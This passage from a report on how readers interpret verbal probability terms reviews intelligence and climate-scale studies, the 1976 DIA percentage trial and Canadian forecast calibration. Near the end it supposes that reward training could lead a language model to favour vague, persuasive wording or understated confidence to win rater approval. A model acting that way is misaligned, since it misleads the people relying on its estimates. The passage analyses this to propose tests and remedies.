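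The share of best estimates that fall in ODNI's range is probably the most useful figure for an official, who has to act on some number. That share was 60 percent for people who saw only the words, but a reader who knew only which side of 50 percent each of these four terms was on, and picked a number on that side at random, would land in the range 40 percent of the time. People who saw only the words evidently knew more than the direction, but not much more.

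The readers' best estimates averaged 73 percent for "likely" and 29 percent for "unlikely", close to the midpoints of the terms' defined ranges, 67.5 and 32.5. But the estimates varied from person to person, with a standard deviation of about 13 points for "likely" and "very likely" and 21 points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The earlier comparison of misreading with rounding assumed 15 points, which is about right for the positive terms but too low for the negative ones.

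American officials are in much the same position as the people who were given a link to the scale, since ODNI assigns numbers to its probability terms but the sentences that use those terms usually leave the numbers out. In the reanalysis, overlap was about 9 points higher with a link than with no scale.

### Words, numbers or both

If readers of the combined format rely mostly on the numbers, the words may be unnecessary. Mandel and Irwin tested this in an experiment with 1,202 participants from the United States and Canada, using NATO's scale. Everyone read about a fictional humanitarian crisis that threatened 1,000 displaced civilians, followed by one forecast from an intelligence analyst. For about half of the participants, the forecast was that half of the civilians would die, and for the rest it was that half would survive. Some read that this outcome was "likely", some read the same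 sentence with the words "namely, there is a 60% - 90% chance" added, and some read only that there was a 60 to 90 percent chance. Other participants got "unlikely" (10 to 40 percent) instead. Participants saw NATO's table beforehand and could look at it again before they answered. The results below are for the 902 people whose table included the numbers.

| Measure | Words | Combined format | Numbers |
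|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate in NATO's range | 40% | 69% | 69% |
| Share of the reader's own range inside NATO's | 40% | 72% | 75% |
| Average distance of best estimate from the midpoint | 21 points | 14 points | 15 points |

Adding numbers to the words improved agreement by about 30 points, but adding words to the numbers had no detectable effect on any of the three measures. The percentages have margins of error of about 5 points, so a small effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

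Six in ten people who were given words alone missed the target range, even though it was 30 points wide and they had just seen the table. Their median readings of "likely" and "unlikely" were almost the same, at about 50 percent. In this group, 37 percent of people answered between 49 and 51 percent, compared with 9 percent of those given words and numbers together and 6 percent of those given numbers alone. Roughly one in nine of the words group answered about 50 percent and left almost no gap between their lowest and highest estimates. These people were no worse than others with numbers, and the researchers suspect that they don't translate probability words into quantities at all.

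The forecast may have made this worse because it was about whether *half* of the civilians would survive, and a hurried reader could easily have answered 50 percent. Participants in the 2019 experiment clearly distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", but they were volunteers interested in the research, whereas the participants in this study came from a commercial survey panel. When the researchers excluded everyone who had answered about 50 percent, agreement was still worse in the words group, but by a smaller margin.

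Even when the sentence included the numerical range, three in ten best estimates fell outside it. Some of that must be carelessness that no wording would fix, since about 19 percent of all participants gave a best estimate outside the bounds they had set themselves.

Mandel and Irwin recommend replacing the words with numerical probabilities. Part of their argument is that pairing a word with a range can mislead. In "It is likely (55 to 80 percent) that they will attack", the range defines the word "likely" and would be the same in any report. A reader could easily mistake it for the analyst's own margin of uncertainty about this attack. The analyst might actually have put the chance at 75 to 85 percent, a range that overlaps two of ODNI's terms and that neither can convey. If the words were dropped, the range could express the analyst's own uncertainty, which is how readers already interpret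 it.

Some evidence suggests that words can mislead readers even beside a number. Knapp, Gardner and Woolf found in 2016 that people overestimated the risks of a cancer treatment much more when a phrase such as "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw the figure alone. However, "common" is a frequency word with a strong everyday meaning, and most people would guess that it means more than 1 in 10. A term that roughly fits its number, as "likely" does, should mislead readers less.

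The other possible remedy is to keep the word and make the numbers specific to the case. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) proposes a default range for each term, which authors may narrow when they have the evidence, for example from "likely (60 to 85 percent)" to "likely (65 to 75 percent)". This would remove most of Mandel and Irwin's objection, but it wouldn't help an author whose range crosses the boundary between terms. It also suits both readers who like words and readers who like numbers. That is about the only argument left for keeping the words, since they don't improve agreement.

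### Climate terms in 24 countries

The combined format originated in work on climate reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has its own standard scale, on which "very likely" means more than 90 percent, "likely" more than 66, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found better agreement when the combined format was used than with words alone or with words and a table.

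A much larger study followed, with almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Budescu, participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and gave a best estimate and bounds for each. One group could consult the panel's table, and the other saw the combined format.

In all 25 samples, readers placed the terms closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu teaches. The combined format roughly doubled agreement for the two extreme terms, from about 16 percent to 32 percent for "very unlikely" and from 19 percent to 37 percent for "very likely". Even with "greater than 90%" in the sentence, more than six in ten readers gave an estimate outside that range. The gains for the middle terms were smaller.

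That is far worse than the 82 percent for ODNI's terms, probably in large part because of the panel's scale. Its extreme ranges are only 10 points wide, and its ranges overlap, so a 95 percent probability is formally both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues point out that a reader can't easily tell whether "likely" stops at 90 percent or continues to 100. They also cite an experiment in which people's readings were drawn less toward 50 percent when the range gave both ends ("66–100%") than when it gave only one (">66%"). Stating both ends seems easy, and the American and NATO scales mostly do so already.

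Interpretation also depends on the subject. People's readings of the climate panel's terms vary with their politics and their attitudes to the environment. Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence sentences, but they asked only one general question about politics. Researchers might well find a link with a more specific measure on a question such as whether a particular government is lying.

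Translation is another source of disagreement. *Lost in translation*, which compared British and Chinese readers of the panel's terms, found that the Chinese readings were further from the official ranges and varied more. In the 24-country study, adding the numbers brought the readings in different languages closer together, as one would expect, because a percentage means the same in every language.

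### Building a scale from readers' own usage

Official scales prescribe what a word should mean. The alternative is to find out what people already mean by it and set the boundaries to match. Ho, Budescu and colleagues did this in two ways in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015).

The peak value method is simpler. The researchers ask many people for the single number that best matches each term, and count how often each number is given for each term. If 20 people give 75 percent for "likely" and 8 give it for "very likely", 75 percent belongs to "likely". The boundary between the two terms goes where the counts are equal.

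The second method uses membership functions, which record how well each probability fits a term for a given person, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A function can be built from three answers: the probability that fits the term best, the lowest that fits and the highest. If someone answers 70, 55 and 85 percent for "likely", the function rises in a straight line from 0 at 55 percent to 1 at 70, then falls back to 0 at 85. If the same person gives 85 percent as the best fit for "very likely", 70 as the lowest and 95 as the highest, that function rises from 0 at 70 to 1 at 85. At 75 percent, "likely" has a membership of 0.67 and "very likely" has 0.33, so "likely" is the better word. At 80 percent the figures are reversed. The lines cross at 77.5 percent, where this person would switch words. The researchers average the functions of everyone in the sample and put the boundary where the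 averaged curves cross.

The peak value method uses one number per person, while a membership function also shows how wide a range of probabilities each person would use the word for.

Ho and colleagues built scales for the climate terms from the answers of 331 to 352 Americans and tested them on British and Australian readers. The ranges built with membership functions contained 50 percent of the British readers' best estimates and 45 percent of the Australian readers'. The panel's own ranges contained 27 and 25 percent, although the readers had access to the panel's table.

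Part of this improvement is automatic, because the new ranges are wider. "Very likely" covers 25 points on the new scale and 10 on the panel's, so even a careless answer falls within it more often. The new scale also started "likely" at 40 percent, which no forecaster could use, since hardly anyone would call a 42 percent event likely. The method set that starting point because it divided the whole span from 0 to 100 percent among four terms, none of which was for the middle.

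The second study used intelligence analysts and included a middle term. The researchers asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. They built two scales from the ratings, one using membership functions and the other using peak values, and checked both against the judgments of 27 British analysts. The membership-function scale matched 79 percent of those judgments and the peak-value scale matched 58 percent, compared with 53 percent for the American official scale and 56 percent for the one that Britain's Defence Intelligence then used. For most phrases, the British analysts' judgments were closer to the American scale than to their own.

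These samples are small, but one result counts against any scale with seven steps. The Canadians gave "likely" and "probably" practically the same meaning, which supports ODNI's decision to pair them. But they also barely distinguished "very likely" from "almost certainly", or "very unlikely" from "remote chance", and ODNI puts the terms in each of these pairs in different ranges. The best-fitting probability for "remote chance" averaged 23 percent, slightly higher than the 19 percent for "very unlikely" and far above the official ceiling of 5 percent.

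Wintle and colleagues also built a scale by asking 809 people what the seven American terms meant out of context. The scale was fairly close to ODNI's. "Roughly even chance" matched almost perfectly, while people put "almost no chance" higher than ODNI does and "almost certainly" lower. Redrawing ODNI's boundaries would therefore help ordinary English-speaking readers only a little. Better boundaries can only bring a term's definition closer to the average reader's interpretation, and most of the error comes from differences among readers.

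The scale also cannot simply follow readers' interpretations at the extremes. If "almost no chance" were redefined to mean anything up to 10 or 15 percent, an author would have no term for 2 percent. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some terms for the ends of the scale. The analysts' reading of "remote chance" suggests that people would need to see the number as well.

### What shifts a reading

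The same person can attach different numbers to the same word. One influence, which psychologists have studied since the 1980s, is the base rate, meaning how often events of that kind happen anyway. Someone who reads that a coup is "likely" may take it to mean 80 percent in a country that has had four in ten years, but 55 percent in a country that has never had one. The reader is in effect combining the author's judgment with prior knowledge, which would be reasonable if the author hadn't already taken that knowledge into account. Training doesn't seem to prevent this. Wintle and colleagues note that weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for certain phrases, vary as much as other people in how they interpret those phrases in other contexts.

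Severity also matters. A term may stand for different numbers when it describes the chance of an infection and the chance of death. Ho and colleagues give the example of a drug regulator, for whom "unlikely" may mean something different for the side effects of an ordinary painkiller than for those of an experimental treatment for a fatal disease. The effect of severity is hard to separate from that of the base rate, because the worst outcomes are usually also the rarest. However, Mandel and Irwin's participants interpreted the terms in much the same way whether the forecast was about civilians surviving or dying.

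Readers disagree more about what negative wording means. In the 2019 experiment, about 55 percent of best estimates for "unlikely" fell within its range across all formats, the lowest share of the four terms. The share for "likely" was 71 percent, although the two ranges are equally wide. In *Quantifying the qualities of language*, Hancock and Volante (2020) found a similar pattern in questionnaires, where people agree fairly well on how strong statements of agreement are but much less on how strong statements of disagreement are.

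Kent had warned that readers would take "improbable" as more negative than the writer intended. The evidence on this is mixed. As Kent predicted, Wintle's participants put "unlikely" below the midpoint of 32.5 percent, averaging 29 percent in the intelligence sentences and 22 percent for the word on its own. In an American survey on the climate terms, however, "unlikely" averaged 44 percent and "likely" only 54, so those readers would have missed most of the difference between the two terms.

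Two phrases can also stand for the same number and still have different effects. *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Teigen and Brun, 1999) examines one such difference, a phrase's direction. Phrases such as "a possibility" or "some chance" direct attention to the event happening, while phrases such as "doubtful" or "uncertain" direct it to the event not happening. Researchers find a phrase's direction by asking people to complete a sentence. Given "It is doubtful that the treatment will work, because ...", nearly everyone supplies a reason why it might fail. Given "There is some possibility that the treatment will work, because ...", they supply a reason why it might succeed. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (2003) showed that a phrase's direction is related to the shape of its membership function.

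Whether a phrase is worded positively or negatively affects decisions. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help as when its effect was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability. Teigen and Brun (2003) later found that people rate the positive phrases as more optimistic. A test of reader agreement would miss this effect, because both groups of readers could give the official number and still choose differently.

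Whether a phrase is positive or negative can even change what readers think of the evidence. The IPCC recommends describing low-probability outcomes with negative terms such as "unlikely" rather than positive ones such as "a small probability". In eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found that people took the negative terms as a sign of lower scientific consensus (*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*). Readers may therefore think a panel of scientists is divided when it calls an outcome "unlikely", even if its members all agree that the chance is 10 percent.

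The official intelligence scales mix terms that draw readers' attention to an event happening with terms that draw it to the event not happening. At 42 percent, the American term is "unlikely", which makes readers think about the event not happening, while the British term is "realistic possibility", which makes them think about it happening. This difference would probably persist even if both agencies printed the number beside the term.

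Another problem with "realistic possibility" is that readers disagree about what it means. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports on an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgments. Participants gave a percentage for each phrase and also said which of two phrases conveyed the higher probability. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility." People also favored round numbers, and readers who do so would hardly notice the difference between 71 and 72 percent. More than half of the estimates were multiples of 10, almost a third ended in 5, and one participant in five gave only round numbers.

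The participants chose to take the quiz, and people who enjoy a quiz about probability phrases are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average reader. They also saw the phrases outside the context of a report. The quiz is therefore better evidence of which phrases are vaguer than others than of how far the general public's interpretations differ from the official scales. If anything, the public probably disagrees more than the participants did.

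### Analysts and officials

Most of these participants had never read an intelligence report. Professionals might do better. A few studies have tested them, but nearly all of those studies tested the people who write the reports rather than the people who read them.

Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, studied 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. The participants saw a chart of people linked to an insurgent group, with an English term such as "highly likely" on each link, and judged how likely each person was to be a member. They had no table defining the terms. Their median readings of "unlikely" (30 percent), "likely" (70 percent) and "highly likely" (85 percent) all fell inside the British ranges. But their median for "remote chance" was also 30 percent, although the British and American scales both put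 it at 5 percent or below. Their median for "realistic possibility" was 60 percent, above its official ceiling of 50 percent.

Although the medians were good, individual readings varied widely. For a typical term, the highest and lowest readings in the group were 64 points apart. When the same term appeared a second time, participants repeated their first answer 84 percent of the time, so each person was fairly consistent even though colleagues interpreted the terms differently. English was not their first language, which may explain some of the trouble with "remote chance", but not all of it, since Ho and colleagues found average readings of 17 percent among British analysts and 23 percent among Canadians.

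An earlier study, *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018), examined the terms British analysts used of their own accord. None of them used "realistic possibility", and "possible" covered anything from 10 to 60 percent.

Professionals also have difficulty with the separate rating of analytic confidence. Low confidence should widen the range around a reader's estimate without moving the estimate itself. Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Among both analysts and laypeople, the rating moved the estimate more than it changed the width of the range. ODNI's ban on combining a confidence rating and a probability estimate in one sentence may not prevent this, since readers can presumably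 still merge the two when they appear in separate sentences.

About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the laypeople translated "likely" and "unlikely" into numbers incoherently when other tasks came between the questions about the best estimate and the bounds. Professional experience seems to help, though a quarter is still a lot for words that analysts use every day. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative than words. Most laypeople also preferred numbers, but the analysts were about equally split.

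None of the participants in these experiments were ministers or senior officials reading a real report. Dhami and colleagues say they had no access to policymakers. However, Wark's older survey suggested that people who used intelligence assessments put lower numbers on the terms than the analysts who wrote the assessments, as happened with "serious possibility".

The 40 percent agreement in Mandel and Irwin's words group is probably too low for officials. Unlike a survey panel, officials care about the answer, see the same vocabulary every week, and can ask the analyst what a word means. The results for analysts are a better guide, and they suggest that officials would do reasonably well on "likely" and badly on "remote". It is harder to guess how much practice helps, because an official who has read a thousand reports may never have learned what number the analyst had in mind.

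## Why agencies chose words, and what their records show

Readers understand a probability better when the sentence includes a number, but intelligence reports usually leave the number out. Agencies have reasons for this, though two have tried numbers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed percentages in some of its reports for at least a year and a half in the 1970s. A Canadian unit recorded numbers for its forecasts without showing them to readers, so researchers could later check how accurate the forecasts were.

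### The fear of false precision

PHIA's official explanation is that British analysts use words so that readers won't think a judgment is more precise than it is, since most intelligence judgments don't rest on quantitative data. Alan Barnes, who ran a division of Canada's strategic intelligence unit, heard similar reasons from Canadian analysts. According to Dhami, they found it hard to calculate a number for something they didn't know and worried that a number would mislead.

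Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, use a thought experiment to argue that an analyst with only a hunch can still honestly give a number. The analyst can try to win a prize either by betting that a certain foreign leader will fall by the end of the year or by drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red and 70 black ones. An analyst who prefers the urn must think the leader's chance of falling is at most 30 percent. If the experimenter changes the mix until the analyst has no preference, the share of red marbles is the analyst's probability, though the belief it measures may be poorly founded.

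In practice the analyst might have no preference anywhere between 25 and 40 red marbles. That is a good reason to write "25 to 40 percent" or "about 30 percent", which hardly anyone would mistake for a measurement. PHIA evidently doesn't think a rough range misleads people, since its own Yardstick defines "likely" as about 55 to about 75 percent. The British reason therefore applies to "a 63 percent chance" but not to "about 65 percent".

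*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) describes experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which a forecaster gave a probability as a term, as 20 percent or as 10 to 30 percent. Before participants learned what happened, the format made no significant difference to how credible they found the forecaster. Collins and Mandel doubt that a brief invented scenario gave people much basis for a rating at that stage, so this is weak evidence that numbers don't seem presumptuous, but PHIA gives no evidence that they do.

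PHIA's position is better supported when it comes to very fine distinctions. In the forecasting tournament that Friedman and colleagues analyzed, rounding to ODNI's seven ranges reduced accuracy for forecasters as a whole by less than 1 percent, so when an analyst of ordinary skill writes 63 rather than 65 percent, the extra precision is probably meaningless.

A language model's internal confidence is a computed number, such as 63.4 percent, rather than a hunch like an analyst's. But it measures how strongly or consistently the model favors an answer, and its decimal is no more meaningful than an extra digit in an analyst's estimate. Rounding to the nearest 5 points, which leaves 21 possible values, would remove most of the false precision. It would probably do little harm, since the models that Dai and Wang tested did best on a scale with that many values.

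### The 1976 trial of percentages

In 1974 and 1975, Pentagon officials complained that intelligence reports often stated conclusions without qualification and failed to put numbers on uncertainty. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces how these complaints led to a trial at DIA, which produces intelligence for the Pentagon. The most influential critic was Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense. According to a 1976 article about the trial, he was dissatisfied with vague phrases such as "hostilities possibly will". Daniel Graham, who ran DIA until shortly before the trial, had worked under Kent and had Kent's table printed inside the cover of the agency's estimates. Graham and a later director, Samuel Wilson, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, intelligence analysts could too.

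The trial began in January 1976. In selected reports, analysts gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was right and a letter for their confidence in the source material, from A (high) to C (low). The agency separated likelihood from confidence almost forty years before the current ICD 203, although the letters rated only confidence in the sources.

At the end of the trial, DIA surveyed 750 readers of its short intelligence notices, and 128 replied. Most favored the percentages, which they said gave them more confidence in the information and made their own briefings more credible. They considered numbers most useful in current intelligence and least useful in basic reference material. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters.

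Only 17 percent of the readers replied, and those who did may have cared more about the subject than the rest. Their praise is also ambiguous, because a percentage may make readers more confident in a report without making the report any better. Several analysts raised roughly this concern, warning that readers would see more precision than the data or an analyst's hunch could justify.

In July 1976, DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in its notices. The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for about two more years. As late as May 1978, officials in the Office of the Secretary of Defense singled it out for praise.

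Marchio has found no definitive explanation in the archives of why it ended. The most important reason was probably that its supporters left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director, Eugene Tighe, had earlier doubted that analysts could quantify uncertainty or that doing so would be useful. There was also little demand outside the Pentagon. Most of the 97 producers and users of intelligence interviewed for a 1977 study seemed satisfied with "probably" and "likely", though they admitted that people understood the words differently. None of them mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow.

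Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices, thought that percentages often didn't work well because some analysts had too little training and the agency didn't consistently check which judgments had come true. The second problem seems more serious, because analysts who never find out how often their 70 percent events happen can't learn what 70 percent means. Analysts who write "likely" have the same problem, and it is easier to overlook when there is no number to check. The trial seems to have ended mainly for bureaucratic reasons, and we can't tell from it whether the percentages helped anyone understand a report or make a better decision.

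At least four National Intelligence Estimates still used odds or percentages between 1992 and 1994. According to Marchio, ODNI's proposed revision of ICD 203 would have let analysts choose between numbers and terms. The version Clapper signed in January 2015 requires the terms.

Some words also express judgments that a numerical probability can't. After the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, the National Intelligence Council began to include a page in its national estimates that explained their vocabulary. The page reserved "might" for events whose likelihood the analysts couldn't assess, much as Kent had reserved "possible". "We cannot rule out" meant that an event was improbable but serious enough to mention. ODNI's seven terms include neither expression, but an AI system could use both.

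### The Canadian records

Barnes's division covered the Middle East and Africa for the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves senior officials across the Canadian government. It had a standard list of terms with numerical equivalents, so that "very unlikely" meant 10 percent and "almost certain" meant 90. The finished reports used the words, and the numbers appeared only in internal versions. David Mandel, the psychologist who studied the records with Barnes, explained in Policy Options that the numbers reminded analysts what the words were supposed to mean and later made it possible to score the forecasts.

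*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 3,881 judgments from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and the rest were explanations or forecasts of the form "if X happens, Y is likely". Analysts had given numbers to 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts. The other 16 percent used words such as "could" or "might", which were too vague to translate into numbers. Outside experts then checked the numbered forecasts against what had happened. They couldn't give a clear yes or no for about a fifth of them, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. After a few more exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained.

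Of those, 94 percent were on the right side of 50 percent. The analysts' Brier score was 0.074, while using the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. The analysts' score stayed below 0.10 when the researchers restored the forecasts with unclear outcomes, or counted the vague ones as 50 percent. Few forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent, so the analysts had not protected themselves by staying near the middle.

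The typical gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies was 12.7 points, and most of it came from underconfidence. Events that the analysts considered probable happened more often than the numbers implied, and events they considered improbable happened less often. The researchers corrected for this with a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50 percent:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

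Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one, and a sets the strength of the correction. When a is 1, the probability stays the same. The best value of a for these records was 2.2, which turns 60 percent into 71, 75 into 92 and 90 into 99. The correction reduced the typical gap to 4.2 points.

Mandel and Barnes also tried a version that used only the nine values on the division's own scale, and the gap was almost as small, at 4.6 points. But this version turned 90 percent into 100 and 10 percent into 0, which risks an infinite logarithmic penalty if a forecast is wrong. Capping the corrected values at, for example, 3 and 97 percent would be safer. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They add that policymakers who already adjust for a source's caution would need to know about the change, or they would correct the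 forecasts a second time.

Underconfidence was worse for forecasts that mattered more to policy and for difficult ones, even though people are normally overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suspect that the cause is accountability, since analysts have to defend their judgments to managers and skeptical officials and know that a confident mistake will hurt them more than a correct but timid forecast. Training may add to the problem. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* points out that analysts learn to beware of overconfidence and hear almost nothing about underconfidence.

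Much more of the record is unusable when forecasts have no numbers attached. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), a follow-up, examined 3,622 forecasts and could translate only 2,013 into probabilities. The other 44 percent were too imprecise, compared with 16 percent in the earlier study. The samples differ, but having to write down a number may well discourage analysts from writing "could". The translatable forecasts were again well calibrated and somewhat underconfident. The good results didn't seem to be due to easy topics, because the reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest.

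All these scores are calculated from the numbers that the official terms stand for, but the officials who received the reports saw only the words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of these Canadian studies and found that accuracy drops substantially if readers rely on their own interpretations of the terms, so readers evidently learned less from the reports than the analysts knew.

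*A comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* found that a prediction market inside the US intelligence agencies was more accurate than traditional analysis, and that analysts who read the reports did not, on average, become more accurate. When readers moved their estimates in the opposite direction to the one a report implied, they tended to be right. We cannot credit the market's success to numbers alone, because a market also pools many people's opinions and puts less pressure on each person.

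### The Abbottabad estimates

Numbers can also confuse officials, as they did in the search for Osama bin Laden. In spring 2011, President Obama's advisers debated whether bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser collected the estimates from published accounts of a key meeting that March. The table pairs each estimate with its term on ODNI's current scale.

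| Who | Estimate | Term on the current US scale |
|---|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team | 95% | very likely or almost certain |
| Most of those present | about 80% | likely or very likely |
| Michael Morell, deputy director of the CIA | 60% | likely |
| The most doubtful | 30 or 40% | unlikely |

Obama complained that the discussion had produced more confusion instead of certainty, and later spoke of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, he concluded that the odds were about 50/50. *The Point of Probabilities* disputes this and argues that Obama's later remark shows he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there.

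If Obama meant 50 percent as an estimate, it was a strange way to summarize the meeting. In a radio interview carried by WUSF (2014), Friedman argued that a coin flip implicitly gave the most weight to the lowest estimates, which were the least credible. If the only opinions were 35 and 80 percent, for example, a weighted average of 50 would give the lower figure twice the weight of the higher.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a president choosing between actions needs a single probability, and that a range always implies one. If 40 and 80 percent are equally plausible, it is like drawing a marble from one of two urns chosen at random, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80. The chance of drawing red is 60 percent. Many people resist this reasoning and prefer known odds to unknown ones, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, which may explain why a president would lower the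 estimate toward 50.

Averaging is less straightforward when the advisers have read the same reports, because five people who agree may all be relying on one piece of evidence. An average also hides disagreement among the advisers, and that disagreement might be a reason to wait for better intelligence. Friedman and Zeckhauser would therefore also state how far the estimate could move if new information arrived.

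If Obama's advisers had used words instead of numbers, Morell and most of the others could all have said "likely", though their estimates were 20 points apart. The meeting would have been calmer, but only because the word hid part of the disagreement, as "serious possibility" did when Kent's colleagues all accepted it. An AI system that consults several models, or runs one model several times, can also get conflicting estimates. It should generally combine them before it reports to the reader, and mention the disagreement separately if it is large.

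### How often analysts follow the scale

An official scale helps only if analysts use it. Even in Barnes's division, whose director cared about the subject, one unconditional forecast in six had no usable probability.

A former American analyst makes a much stronger claim in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst recalls writing and editing thousands of assessments, of which only a "tiny percentage" used the ICD 203 framework. This figure is one person's recollection in an opinion article rather than a count. It is also hard to interpret because, according to the article, analysts frequently write "likely" and "unlikely", which are both ODNI terms. Perhaps they write them without consulting the table, in which case the reports would look compliant while the words kept their everyday meanings.

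The author blames the scale itself, arguing that seven categories are too many and that the best intelligence often reaches an official in a quick email or phone call, where nobody consults a table. The author proposes four categories and thinks analysts would use them more. That may be true, but the complaint that analysts must distinguish probabilities in steps of 5 points is exaggerated, since "likely" alone covers 25 points. The difficulty of consulting a table is also no reason to give an AI system a simpler scale, because a program can look up the right term every time.

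The author also asked ChatGPT how likely a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine was, using the proposed categories, and it answered "Possible (30–50%)". On ODNI's scale, that range covers parts of both "unlikely" and "roughly even chance", so a developer who changed the scale would also change how encouraging the answer sounded.

### Why people prefer to send words

People outside intelligence agencies also often say they prefer to express probabilities in words, even when they would rather receive them as numbers. In one survey, 50 of 66 Norwegian family doctors said they would use words to tell a patient how likely a flu vaccine was to work.

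In *Do people really prefer verbal probabilities?*, Juanchich and Sirota found that the evidence that speakers prefer words is less consistent than most psychologists assume. Many experiments offered a choice between a vague word and an exact percentage, so people who chose the word may only have wanted to be vague. When another team offered "possible" against "a likelihood of 30%–40%", most people chose the numbers. In Juanchich and Sirota's own experiments, people mostly used words for gaps in their own knowledge and numbers for uncertainty about frequencies, but the difference shrank greatly once both formats were equally precise. This counts against the British argument, because it suggests that a numerical range can offer much of what analysts like about words.

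Using words instead of numbers can hurt a forecaster's reputation, although some critics suspect that forecasters choose words to avoid blame. Jenkins and colleagues found that when something "unlikely" happened, people thought less of the forecaster than if the forecast had been 20 percent. Collins and Mandel tested this more fully in two experiments, with 258 and 601 participants. Participants imagined that they had acted on a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or on a roughly equivalent percentage. They then learned what the stock did and judged the adviser's accuracy, responsibility and trustworthiness.

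People found advisers who gave a low-probability forecast as a number more credible than those who used a word when the forecast turned out wrong, and less credible when it turned out right. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. This seems to be because "unlikely" amounts to advice not to buy, whereas "a 20 percent chance" leaves the decision more open. People then gave credit or blame for the advice they thought they had received. Once the researchers took this into account, the adviser's numerical accuracy mattered very little.

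A well-calibrated forecaster who says "unlikely" for 20 percent events would gain credibility from the word four times in five, when the event doesn't happen. But hardly anyone praises an intelligence agency for an invasion that didn't happen, while a surprise invasion can lead to a public inquiry, so a number probably protects an agency better than a word does.

Another reason to prefer words is that they help people who want to persuade rather than inform. In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) told people the exact chance of drawing a red ball from a box and had them describe it to someone who didn't know. The senders wrote one message with a number and one with a word, then chose which to send. When they earned money for getting the receiver to guess accurately, only 14 percent chose the word. The share was 25 percentage points higher when they earned money for getting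 the receiver to guess high, or to guess low. In a second experiment, in which academics described research findings to government policymakers, the share rose by 29 points.

The senders exaggerated with numbers too, but those who preferred words exaggerated more when they used words. Thaler and colleagues think vagueness makes exaggerating comfortable. A sender who knows the chance is 61 percent can write "probable", hope the receiver thinks of 66, and not feel like a liar. Receivers' guesses moved about 15 points in the direction the senders wanted, and knowing the senders' incentives did little to protect them.

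Persuasive incentives also made senders 30 points more likely to choose an interval 10 points wide over an exact number. A range is a good way to address the fear of false precision, but it also lets a dishonest sender be deliberately vague. Requiring senders to report the middle of the range as well would make this harder.

### Which motives could apply to a trained model

People often express doubt in words, and a language model may do the same simply because it learns from their writing, even without analysts' motives. A model has no career to protect, no committee will question it about a missed coup, and it has no obvious need to avoid feeling like a liar. The difficulty of calculating a number is also a weaker excuse, because developers can measure a model's internal confidence, even if the result needs correcting.

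Training can also create something like a motive, because developers often reward a model for answers that human raters or other models prefer. If raters favor answers that convince them, the model is in a similar position to Thaler's paid senders, whether or not it intends anything. Vague wording could then get better ratings, since a rater can mark "95 percent" as badly wrong but may let "likely" pass. Raters who already know the correct answer might also prefer "unlikely" to "20 percent" when the claim is false, like Collins and Mandel's investors.

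These are inferences from experiments on people, but a developer could test them by rewarding one copy of a model for the accuracy of a reader's estimate and another for moving that estimate in a chosen direction. If the second copy used more words and wider ranges, persuasion would be a plausible explanation for vague language in models too.

AI models could develop the Canadian analysts' caution in the same way. A model that is penalized more for a confident error than it is rewarded for a confident correct answer will learn to understate its probabilities, and more so if the penalty is larger on important questions. Rewarding it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, removes this incentive. The rule requires a number for every claim, so a developer would have to record one, as Barnes's analysts did, even when the reader sees only a word.

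## Whether language models give the terms the same meaning as people

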